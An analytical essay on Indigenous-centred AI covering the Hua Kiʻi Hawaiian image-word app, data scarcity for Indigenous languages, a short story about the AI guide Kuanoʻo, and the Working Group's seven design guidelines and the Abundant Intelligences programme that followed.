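"Backpack" caused the opposite problem. Arista and Nāhuewai each had a different word for it, so they asked other Hawaiians on Facebook, and "they just got more words", as Moses recalled in Dragonfly's *Documenting indigenous perspectives on AI* (2019). According to the slides for a 2021 class by Arista, Davison and colleagues, in *How to Build-Your-Own Practical A.I. Tools for Language Maintenance*, twenty people in ten places offered five main terms, and the most popular, *pāiki hāʻawe*, got only six mentions. One teacher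 said that a student had coined another, *ʻeke kua*. Arista saw a regional pattern, with Maui and Hawaiʻi island favouring one set of words and Oʻahu and Kauaʻi another. Twenty respondents are too few to establish that pattern, but their answers show that a table with one Hawaiian word per English label leaves out other words people use.

Cheyenne posed a harder problem. Michael Running Wolf told the team that a smoking pipe has one name when assembled and another when taken apart for storage. A longer table wouldn't help, because the recogniser would have to detect a difference that its English labels don't capture.

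### What the team built and what it planned

By the end of the week, the team had a web app that took a photograph and returned a Hawaiian word. Its instructions were icons, so learners didn't have to read or type English. Most of the other features in the development account were still only planned. Users would see how certain the result was, scroll through alternative words, vote for the best one and suggest others, with a note on dialect or usage. The app would also offer the languages of the territory where the phone was, and be available in the Android and Apple app stores.

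The voting plan confuses how likely an object is to be identified correctly with which word people prefer for it. MobileNet's percentage measures how likely it is that the picture shows a backpack, but the team wanted votes for *pāiki* over *ʻeke* to change that percentage. A later developer would need to keep separate scores. Voting also gives a first-year student as much say as an elder, which is hard to reconcile with Arista's view that authority over words should come from expertise.

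Using location would also be difficult for political reasons. The team wanted to use digital maps of language areas, but pointed out that many places have none, that territories overlap, and that peoples may disagree about whose land is whose.

Accounts differ on whether the prototype included Northern Cheyenne. According to the development account, it contained "Hawaiian and Northern Cheyenne repositories so far", but a few pages later Michael Running Wolf writes that only Hawaiian was completed in time. Moses told Dragonfly that the team had built it for both languages. The technical details probably explain the difference. Software compared the 90 labels with a Cheyenne dictionary and listed the five most likely translations for each, for a person to review. The team therefore had Cheyenne data, but apparently no finished Cheyenne word list.

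### Arista's case for the archives

In her essay *Indigenizing AI*, Arista argues that a dictionary is a poor foundation for a language tool because it presents words without their context. She and Caroline Running Wolf quote Mary Kawena Pukui, who spent decades compiling the standard Hawaiian dictionary. Pukui often remarked that a person could master the grammar and a large vocabulary and still miss words "sweetly spoken and sourly meant". There was no dictionary of Hawaiian written in Hawaiian, so everyone had to look words up through another language.

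Living elders can't supply all the missing context. Arista cites an estimate that fewer than 300 native speakers remain, and she says immersion-school graduates speak a markedly different Hawaiian from the elders who taught her. But nineteenth-century Hawaiians eagerly adopted writing and print, and they left newspapers, letters, chants, prayers and histories that make up the largest archive in any Indigenous language of North America. Arista wants people with deep training to read this archive and use it to shape both a system's data and how the system organises that data. For her, recirculating ancestors' words also carries on their *mana*, or spiritual power.

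This argument is good for Kuanoʻo, the talking guide that the team hoped to build one day, but weaker for Hua Kiʻi. Old newspapers could supply sentences showing how people used older words, which a table of nouns can't, but they won't settle what to call a backpack. The app's makers also wanted to record how people speak today, and they don't explain which to follow when current usage differs from the archive.

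### An English AI with a Hawaiian veneer

The team itself made the most serious criticism of the app. Without the time or pictures to train its own recogniser, it "could not avoid building an English AI app with a veneer of Hawaiian". Caroline Running Wolf and Arista quote the poet Audre Lorde's warning that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house. They answer that their elders left them work to do, and that they can replace the Western parts gradually. Michael Running Wolf adds that if Indigenous people don't influence AI now, it will be another tool "used on us not for us".

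The reply justifies starting with borrowed tools, but better word lists alone would not remove the veneer. A community also needs its own pictures and categories. Michael Running Wolf said each new object requires hundreds of images, so a recogniser for 100 Hawaiian plants would need tens of thousands.

Team Prototype discovered that a Māori app called Kupu already worked much the same way. The telecoms company Spark, the Te Aka Māori Dictionary and Google had launched it in September 2018. According to NZEdge's *How Spark Helped NZ Learn Māori*, it combined Google's image recognition and translation services with the dictionary's data. Te Aka's Dean Mahuta told RNZ (2018) that a photo of an apple could bring up the Māori for "apple", "fruit" and the apple's colour, with links to recordings and sample phrases. LBB's *Spark Releases Kupu 2.0 to Support Te Reo Māori in The Classroom* (2019)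 reported that Kupu had more than 177,000 downloads and translated over 2.7 million images in its first year. Kupu also lets users report bad translations, a feature that Hua Kiʻi's makers only planned.

Hua Kiʻi is stronger evidence than Kupu that Indigenous communities can build AI for themselves. It was far more limited, but six people made it in a week with free software that others could copy. Caroline Running Wolf and Arista also took Kupu as evidence, but it is weak evidence because few communities can get help from Google, a national phone company and an established dictionary team.

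### Dreams of Kuanoʻo

Before settling on a photo dictionary, the team imagined a headset assistant that such an app might lead to. Kuanoʻo, whose name means thoughtful or comprehending, would translate simultaneously and tell wearers the stories of the land they were standing on. Michael Running Wolf's short story *Dreams of Kuanoʻo* shows her interacting with a retired American marketing executive who lands in an independent Queendom of Hawaiʻi.

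The visitor has to wear a headset. Speaking English in public costs 0.001 of a cryptocurrency coin for every five seconds, except in "Free Speech Zones", and the zone with the Waikīkī bars has a ten-hour queue. Kuanoʻo looks up the visitor's driving record and credit history, finds that his friendliness score is only 3.4, and doubles his rate. When he calls her a con woman, the other passengers glare and his score drops to 3.32. Below 3.3, the Queendom will deport him and fine him one coin, which is what he would now pay for about 42 minutes of English. He can complain, but the call costs extra and the operators speak only Hawaiian. At baggage claim, an official guide called mPal recites a compulsory history lesson, and Kuanoʻo interrupts to point out that the United States stole the land.

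The story comically reverses the colonial suppression of Hawaiian by making an American who was once stationed on Oʻahu with the army pay to speak English. Michael Running Wolf clearly likes Kuanoʻo, and in the technical outlook that follows he treats her as a goal, ending with "Kuanoʻo is within reach!" He doesn't discuss the fines or the scores there. So the story reads mainly as a hope for a country where Hawaiian is the normal language and its people own the technology.

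It is still a warning about what such a guide could become. Kuanoʻo monitors the visitor's brain activity, and strangers' disapproval can help get him deported. Those powers would be dangerous in the hands of any government, even one with a just grievance. They also don't serve the language very well. Kuanoʻo speaks to the visitor in English, and the only foreign greeting the visitor manages is a whistle in Ditto-Man, a language from a video game.

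### What became of the app

Hua Kiʻi continued as a demonstration and a teaching aid. For the 2021 class, its makers released a version that anyone could copy and host on the programming site GitHub. Users open one file and replace the Hawaiian words with their own, according to the instructions in *Hua Ki'i static website version for ICLDC 2021*. Arista and colleagues acknowledged in their slides that the prototype still lacked some features they wanted. There is no sign that the planned store version, with voting and location, ever came out.

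Other teachers have used Hua Kiʻi in their lessons. In CoEDL's *Indigenous AI* exercise, students rebuild the app, consider what an Indigenous community in Australia would need from it, and then train a recogniser to see how much labelling that takes.

The most direct successor came out of a July 2022 camp for Lakota high-school students in South Dakota, which both Running Wolfs helped to organise. According to the New Mexico Humanities Council's *Indigenous in AI* (2022), the students photographed medicinal plants in the Black Hills, labelled the pictures and built a phone app that gives the plants' Lakota names. They used transfer learning, which means retraining an existing recogniser on new examples. The underlying model still came from elsewhere, but in three weeks the students had retrained it to recognise what they chose, a step Team Prototype had no time for.

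### Conversation in 2026, and the missing data

When Michael Running Wolf listed the components of Kuanoʻo, he judged that conversational AI was the only one that did not yet exist. In 2026 people can hold a spoken conversation in English with an AI on their phones. The remaining obstacle is a shortage of data for Indigenous languages, which he expected.

Some products converse in such languages. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Danielle Boyer developed Skobots, small robots whose chatbot draws on a set of animal stories and answers in English and an Indigenous language. Amazon advertises conversational AI for learners of Māori and Tongan, which the New Zealand company Kiwa Digital built with Amazon's technology. The advertising is evidence that the product is on sale, but it doesn't establish how well the product speaks Tongan.

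*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested models on how languages work and sorted the languages into six groups by how much digital material each has. Every model did better on languages with more material. Larger models gained more from plentiful data but could not make up for its absence. Navajo has far more speakers than most Native American languages, yet it was in the second-lowest group. The test did not measure conversation, but a model that does poorly on a language's structure is unlikely to speak it well.

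A model's training data also affects what it writes about. *Translation and data ethics* (2026) discusses a case in which a model, asked to write about breakfast in Urdu, wrote fluently about bacon and eggs, which is another example of the "ski" problem.

For *BYOL* (2026), short for "Bring Your Own Language", researchers worked with the government of Nunavut on Inuktitut, the language of the Inuit of eastern Canada. They found that putting a translation system between the user and the language model raised accuracy by about 14% over using the model directly in Inuktitut. Hua Kiʻi's makers had used much the same arrangement because they had no alternative. It improves answers for now but leaves the model's assumptions unchanged, and the researchers still call data scarcity "a central limitation".

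The largest effort to collect Hawaiian-language data is Lauleo, an app from several Hawaiian organisations and Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster where Keoni Mahelona works. Michael Running Wolf had estimated that speech recognition for a whole language would need hundreds to thousands of hours of audio with matching text. Transcribing one hour of Hawaiian by hand takes about 30 hours (University of Hawaiʻi, 2025), so 100 hours would keep one person busy for a year and a half. Lauleo avoids this work by giving people sentences to read aloud, so each recording already has matching text. In a competition in early 2025, teams had to read for at least four hours to qualify for the large cash prizes (UH Hilo, 2025), and most of the audio came from that contest (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025). The organisers hope to use the results to transcribe old recordings of native speakers. A system trained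 on people reading prepared sentences may struggle with elders talking freely on old tapes, so some hand transcription will probably still be necessary.

Hawaiian-language schools have tried language models for a narrower job, helping to review their tests. Most of the specialists who check the tests' statistical quality can't read Hawaiian, and translating every question for them burdens a small staff. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025) describes a trial of models that work from supplied documents, in a closed system that leaves the community in charge of its language and data.

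Many languages have too few speakers to hold a contest like Lauleo's. The Running Wolfs now lead First Languages AI Reality, a project at the Montreal AI institute Mila that aims to reduce the amount of data speech recognition needs, starting with the Wakashan languages of British Columbia and Washington State. According to Mila, speech recognition usually takes hundreds of hours of recordings, while many Indigenous languages have at most a few dozen first-language speakers. Michael Running Wolf also told Marketplace that he wanted people to be able to put on a headset and speak Cheyenne or Lakota in a virtual world. This idea is similar to Kuanoʻo, but doesn't include border police.

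A computer can make little use of even a large archive until someone has turned the pages into clean text. Researchers were still working on that for Lakota in October 2026, in *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026). OCR is software that reads scanned print. Scarcity has also made the material more attractive to outsiders. Michael Running Wolf says in Canadian Geographic's *AI can help protect threatened languages — but it can also exploit them* (2026) that AI developers want Indigenous-language data because it is "unpoisoned by those language models". The nineteenth-century newspapers and letters that Arista wanted to build from fit that description, since people wrote them more than a century before such models existed.

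## The guidelines, the 2020 release and what followed

The Working Group intended its Guidelines for Indigenous-centred AI Design for readers including the developers who now want Indigenous-language data. The text is three pages long, and the group calls it the closest thing in the volume to a summary of what participants thought. The guidelines are based on a complaint about AI ethics that is repeated throughout the introduction.

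### The quarrel with AI ethics

The Working Group objects that the AI ethics declarations of 2017 and 2018 put humans first and treated cultural values as secondary, something for designers to consider after supposedly universal ones. The group adds that people have often used universal ethics to push aside the values Indigenous communities live by.

A reader can accept the complaint about culture without accepting the one about humans or having a view about rocks or machines. For example, a singer might let a company record a song that belongs to a whole family. The singer's permission would satisfy a rule based on individual consent, even though the song wasn't the singer's to give.

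The complaint about putting humans first is harder to defend when applied to AI. The Working Group warns that people who think of AI only as useful will at best build their own prejudices into it and at worst treat it as a slave. Lewis told Davidson that the world would be better "for all of us" if people respected AI systems and taught the systems to respect them. This argument appeals largely to human benefit, so someone who puts humans first could agree with it.

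The contributors don't reject universal values altogether. According to Davidson, Caroline Running Wolf hoped that AI designers would come to respect Indigenous data sovereignty as a basic human right, which is itself a universal standard. The contributors seem to object mainly to who gets to decide which values count as universal.

Hēmi Whaanga, a linguist who specialises in Māori, takes a darker view in his essay. At a gathering of cultural and technological experts in New Zealand, Professor Rangi Matamua had asked whether AI was "the new (r)evolution or the new colonizer" for Indigenous peoples. Whaanga worries first about language, because a people passes on its knowledge through stories, songs, place names and genealogies. If it loses its language, it loses the means of passing these on, and eventually its identity and power. He cites an estimate that at least half the world's languages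 may face extinction by the end of the century, and asks whether AI will speed this up. He also quotes the Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who argued that political and economic control is never complete until the coloniser also controls how people see themselves.

Whaanga's example of modern colonialism is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested millions of Facebook profiles without permission. It isn't a very good example, because the firm didn't replace one people's understanding of the world with another's. The language model that wrote about bacon and eggs when asked for an Urdu breakfast is closer to what Ngũgĩ feared.

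Whaanga leaves Matamua's question open, saying that no single paper could settle it. He reviewed the global AI codes and found that they rarely discussed Indigenous concerns, with a report for the Australian Council of Learned Academies as the exception. He wants Indigenous people to help write such principles. This is slightly at odds with the distrust of universal ethics expressed in the introduction, though a global rule that each community controls its own data would be consistent with both.

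### Seven guidelines

The Working Group hopes that Indigenous communities will use the guidelines as a starting point for writing their own, and that outside technologists and policy-makers will use them to begin conversations with communities about working together. It warns repeatedly that the guidelines are no substitute for a relationship with a specific community.

The label "v.1" signals that the group expected others to adapt the text. The order of the list carries no ranking.

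| Guideline | The idea | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | Indigenous knowledge is often rooted in a territory but can help with global problems | Design in partnership with a specific community, so that the system helps care for it and still connects to the wider world |
| Relationality and reciprocity | Humans and non-humans depend on one another, and AI systems belong to that circle | Build those relationships into the design, and let the community decide the system's place among them |
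| Responsibility, relevance and accountability | Indigenous people are often concerned mainly with their duties to their communities | Provide something the community has a use for, and answer to the community before anyone else |
| Governance from Indigenous protocols | Customary rules should be the foundation for governing the use, role and rights of AI | Learn the community's protocols and help adapt them to designing, building and releasing the system |
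| The cultural nature of computation | Every technical system expresses somebody's culture | Identify the assumptions in one's own design and make room for other people's |
| Ethics across the extended stack | Do no harm, from the mine to the return of materials to the earth | Trace the hardware and energy from extraction to disposal |
| Data sovereignty | Communities control how others collect, analyse and use their data, and who holds the rights | Get the community's decision at each stage and build a system that can respect it |

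### A company wants the tapes

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to train a speech recogniser on 300 hours of interviews with elders. A community radio station holds the tapes and has put some of them online.

Under the data sovereignty guideline, the company can't simply download the online interviews, even if the law allows it, because the community decides when to share its data. The community also controls what others do with that data, so permission to transcribe the tapes wouldn't cover using them to clone an elder's voice. The guidelines on locality and accountability require the company to make something this community wants, so it can't use the interviews only as a little extra training data for a global product.

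The company may object that it needs far more speech than one community will provide. Lewis concedes in Concordia University's *A new research program led by Concordia is Indigenizing artificial intelligence* that ethical collection yields tiny amounts of data by industry standards, but argues that small datasets could push researchers towards different methods. That hope is reasonable, but the guidelines would forbid scraping even if no such methods emerged.

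Other guidelines would change the engineering. Developers usually score a speech recogniser by how many words it gets wrong against a human transcript. If the transcripts use one standard spelling, an elder's dialect forms count as errors, and the developer will train the system to remove them. The guideline on the cultural nature of computation would require the company to notice this and ask speakers which forms to keep. The guideline on protocols would require it to find out whether some stories are only for a certain season or family, and to leave those out or restrict them. Somebody with the right knowledge would first have to listen to all the recordings, which would take nearly two months at 40 hours a week.

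Relationality is the hardest guideline to apply here. Under it, a developer should design the system to "understand" how humans and non-humans depend on one another, but a recogniser only turns sound into text. The company could record who is speaking, to whom and about which place, so that the words stay connected to people and land. The guideline on governance mentions the "rights of AI entities", but it's hard to see what rights a speech recogniser could use.

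A strict reading of do-no-harm would stop the project because the chips depend on mining, which is close to Kite's position. It might also be read more loosely to mean training a small model on machines the station already owns. The Working Group sets no threshold between the two readings.

The biggest gap is that the guidelines don't make clear who within a community can give consent. The station has the tapes, an elected council governs, and the elders' families may care more than either. The guidelines give the decision to "communities" and contain no procedure for a family that objects after the council has agreed. They also offer little help if the council refuses and young learners badly want the tool. Passing on knowledge between generations is one of the guidelines' stated goals, but the guidelines aren't ranked, so a developer can't tell how much weight that goal carries against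 the council's control of the data.

If a family withdraws its grandmother's interview, the company can delete the file, but a model trained on the interview has already learned from it. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without it. The guidelines cover data and don't mention trained models, so the company could delete every tape, keep the model and say that it had complied. The Working Group wants a fundamental review of "ownership" and "property", which it regards as products of non-Indigenous law, but it proposes no replacements. In the meantime, the community would need an ordinary contract that settles who controls the model, who may retrain it and what happens after a withdrawal.

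The contract should cover price as well. In BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, Krystal Tsosie, a Navajo geneticist, described the equivalent problem in health research, where companies use Indigenous communities' data to develop products that those communities often can't get or afford. The Working Group asks for fair access and clear benefits but doesn't say how large a share is fair.

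The guidelines are voluntary. No one inspects a developer who claims to follow them, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. A community that holds the only copies of its recordings can refuse to hand them over, which gives it bargaining power. Once the recordings are online, it has to rely on the law, publicity or the developer's conscience.

### Free to read, but not openly licensed

The title page is dated 30 January 2020, but the public announcements came in July. CIFAR's appeared on 9 July, and ILR Today (2020) carried Concordia's on 14 July. In July 2026, the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's website still listed the paper as forthcoming in spring 2020.

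Readers can download the volume free from Spectrum, Concordia's research repository, under the DOI 10.11573/spectrum.library.concordia.ca.00986506. COAR's *Spectrum Research Repository* describes Spectrum as open access, but the volume's copyright notice grants no licence to republish or rewrite the paper. Under the notice, each signed text belongs to its author, and the unsigned ones, including the guidelines, belong to the Working Group. The Canadian Centre for Architecture's catalogue entry for the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group (2020) volume is labelled both "Open access content" and "Standard Copyright".

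Keeping the rights makes sense for a book that contains a story in a sacred style and a family's teachings about sweat lodges. It is less convenient for the guidelines, which the Working Group expects communities to modify. A community that did so probably wouldn't expect a lawsuit, but an explicit licence for those three pages would have removed the doubt.

### Who has used it

The paper soon reached people outside the group. Abdilla's consultancy ran an incubator on Indigenous protocols for AI in March 2021, and Caroline Running Wolf presented such protocols at an EU–Canada workshop the next month. In *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, Sapignoli and Hudson (2026) describe how Abdilla's team turned Aboriginal cultural protocols into standards and rules that a program can follow. That work comes closest to putting the guideline on governance into practice.

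Sapignoli and Hudson call the Honolulu meeting a key moment in the Indigenous AI movement. They also write that "representatives from fourteen communities" attended, but the participants had said they were not representatives. This error could lead a policy-maker to think that those communities have already been consulted.

Evidence that the position paper influenced policy is weaker. In *Beyond Human-Centered AI*, the technologist Suhair Khan cites it alongside a 2023 UNESCO report that argues for including Indigenous perspectives in AI. The two publications make similar arguments, but this doesn't establish that UNESCO drew on the position paper. Andrews, writing for a legal-education site in British Columbia, refers non-Indigenous readers to the Working Group's website to learn more. The group hoped for this sort of use, since a lawyer who follows the link may go on to talk to a community,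 but it creates no binding rule.

The Working Group's website lists no second version of the guidelines. A second version would most likely come from Abundant Intelligences, the research programme that grew out of the workshops. Its expected results include new Indigenous-centred design guidelines.

### Abundant Intelligences

Lewis, at Concordia, and Whaanga, at Massey University in New Zealand, co-direct the programme. Many of the workshop participants helped write the proposal and then joined the team, according to OCAD University. The funding runs from March 2023 to February 2029.

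The programme's funding is much larger than that of the workshops. SSHRC's *Indigenous-Led AI* puts the main Canadian government grant at more than C$22 million, and the University of Hawaiʻi (2023) rounds it to C$23 million. Tikanga in Technology (2025), a report from a Māori research project, gives $26 million plus a second Canadian grant of $3 million and dates both to 2024. The $26 million may be in New Zealand dollars, but the 2024 date doesn't fit a programme that started in 2023. The MacArthur Foundation's *Concordia University* page lists another $500,000.

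The programme began with 37 researchers from eight universities and 12 community organisations. Its page later listed 48 people at 13 universities or research institutes and eight community organisations. Unless the two counts use different definitions, it gained academic institutions and lost community organisations, which is the wrong direction for a programme that wants communities to lead.

In *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) go further than the position paper. They argue that the AI industry has an epistemology problem rather than an ethics problem, because it works with too narrow an idea of what counts as knowledge and intelligence. They mainly criticize a 2007 definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which describes intelligence as a measure of how well an agent can achieve goals across many environments. They object that this makes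 intelligence the property of a lone individual and leaves out the relationships the individual is born into. They also trace part of the definition to a 1994 statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, which ranked racial groups by average IQ.

The definition's ancestry is a good reason to examine it closely but doesn't refute it, and Legg and Hutter's environments can include other people. The better objection is that the definition doesn't specify whose goals count. For example, the programme's Hawaiian team wants to build software that advises on looking after soil, drawing on both soil science and Hawaiian farming practice, because its members think existing tools are designed only to get more out of the land. A system that maximised this year's harvest could be very intelligent by Legg and Hutter's measure and still ruin the field.

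That team is one of four "pods", research groups based near the communities they work with. The others are a pod in Canada that works on Blackfoot and Haudenosaunee stories, one in New Zealand that works on Māori approaches to data, and Kite's centre at Bard College. Each pod is supposed to start by listening to a community, then imagine a system with its members before turning any of their knowledge into a form a computer can process. Community members then test the prototypes and ask for changes.

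The programme bases its handling of data on two older sets of principles instead of the 2020 guidelines. OCAP, a Canadian First Nations standard, stands for ownership, control, access and possession. CARE, which came out of a 2018 workshop in Botswana, stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Lewis and colleagues also plan agreements under which communities keep the rights to their cultural property, benefit directly from it and share in executive decisions about its use. Such an agreement would answer several of the questions about the radio station's tapes if it covered the trained model.

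Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that Indigenous knowledge and computing may prove too hard to combine, or that combining them may not improve AI in the way they hope. They also acknowledge that many communities are wary of sharing any knowledge with universities. They argue that even a failed project would leave behind more Indigenous people trained in AI and a network of researchers and communities. That is true, but C$23 million is a lot to spend for those benefits alone.

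So far the programme has mostly built an organisation. It held its first residency, inspired by the Honolulu workshops, in California in 2023, according to Abundant Intelligences' *Montalvo Residency Report*. In *Making space for Indigenous AI*, Lewis told The Eastern Door, a Mohawk newspaper, that the team had spent most of a year "putting the plumbing in place". The main technical work is scheduled for the programme's last two years, which begin in March 2027, so it's too early to judge the prototypes.

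In July 2026 the programme and Mila held their second Indigenous AI Gathering in Montreal. More than 230 people came and over 600 watched online, according to Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026). Students from a seven-week Mila course showed what they had built, including LandLens, which helps Indigenous nations judge the combined effects of decades of land development, and a dental-care app that stores health data locally. BetaKit reported that the students designed their systems to run inside the community, with no data leaving the network. A small team can evidently build data sovereignty into a system in a few weeks. The students may equally have learned about data sovereignty from OCAP or from the position paper.

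Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke at the gathering and acknowledged the "scar tissue" left by the government's past use of Indigenous data. Abundant Intelligences later published an essay in which the Concordia doctoral student Robert Marinov complained that the minister's "AI for All" strategy had started to sound like "Inequality for Most". Animikii's *News spanning the theory to the practice of Indigenous Data Governance* (2026) links to the essay.

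### Doubts about Indigenous AI

Sapignoli and Hudson raise two cautions about Indigenous AI that also apply to the position paper. One is that such projects still run on existing infrastructure, so a community can gain a say in a project and still depend on that infrastructure. The station in the example might control every tape but rent its computing from a distant company. Speakers at the Montreal gathering called for Indigenous-owned infrastructure. That would help, but few communities could afford much of it, and none could easily make its own chips.

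The other caution is that presenting Indigenous thought only as an alternative to Western technology turns its holders into outsiders and overlooks how much they already mix the two. Sapignoli and Hudson mention a Māori performance group that used ChatGPT to draft part of a haka about AI for a national festival in 2025, then refined the words themselves. The position paper's introduction is open to this criticism because it sharply contrasts Western and Indigenous frameworks. The Hua Kiʻi team's work is a good answer to the criticism because it mixed the two, adding Hawaiian words to an English image recogniser.

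Khan, who writes as an outsider, finds the field closely knit, with a few prominent voices, and wants more from outside the English-speaking world. That is a fair point, since the workshops drew mainly on communities in New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. Abundant Intelligences has since added team members from Africa, but all its pods are in Canada, the United States and New Zealand.

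Some Indigenous people would rather have nothing to do with AI. Lewis acknowledged this to The Eastern Door but said that "AI is going to happen", so it's better to fight for a place at the table, or preferably to build a separate one. Whaanga had asked in his 2020 essay whether AI was inevitable for Indigenous peoples, and Lewis, his co-director, now assumes it is. This is a good argument against ignoring AI, since companies can use a community's data whether or not its members pay attention. It's a much weaker argument against refusing a particular system. A community can learn how speech recognition works, listen to a company's proposal and still decide not to share its tapes, and the data sovereignty guideline would require the company to accept that decision.
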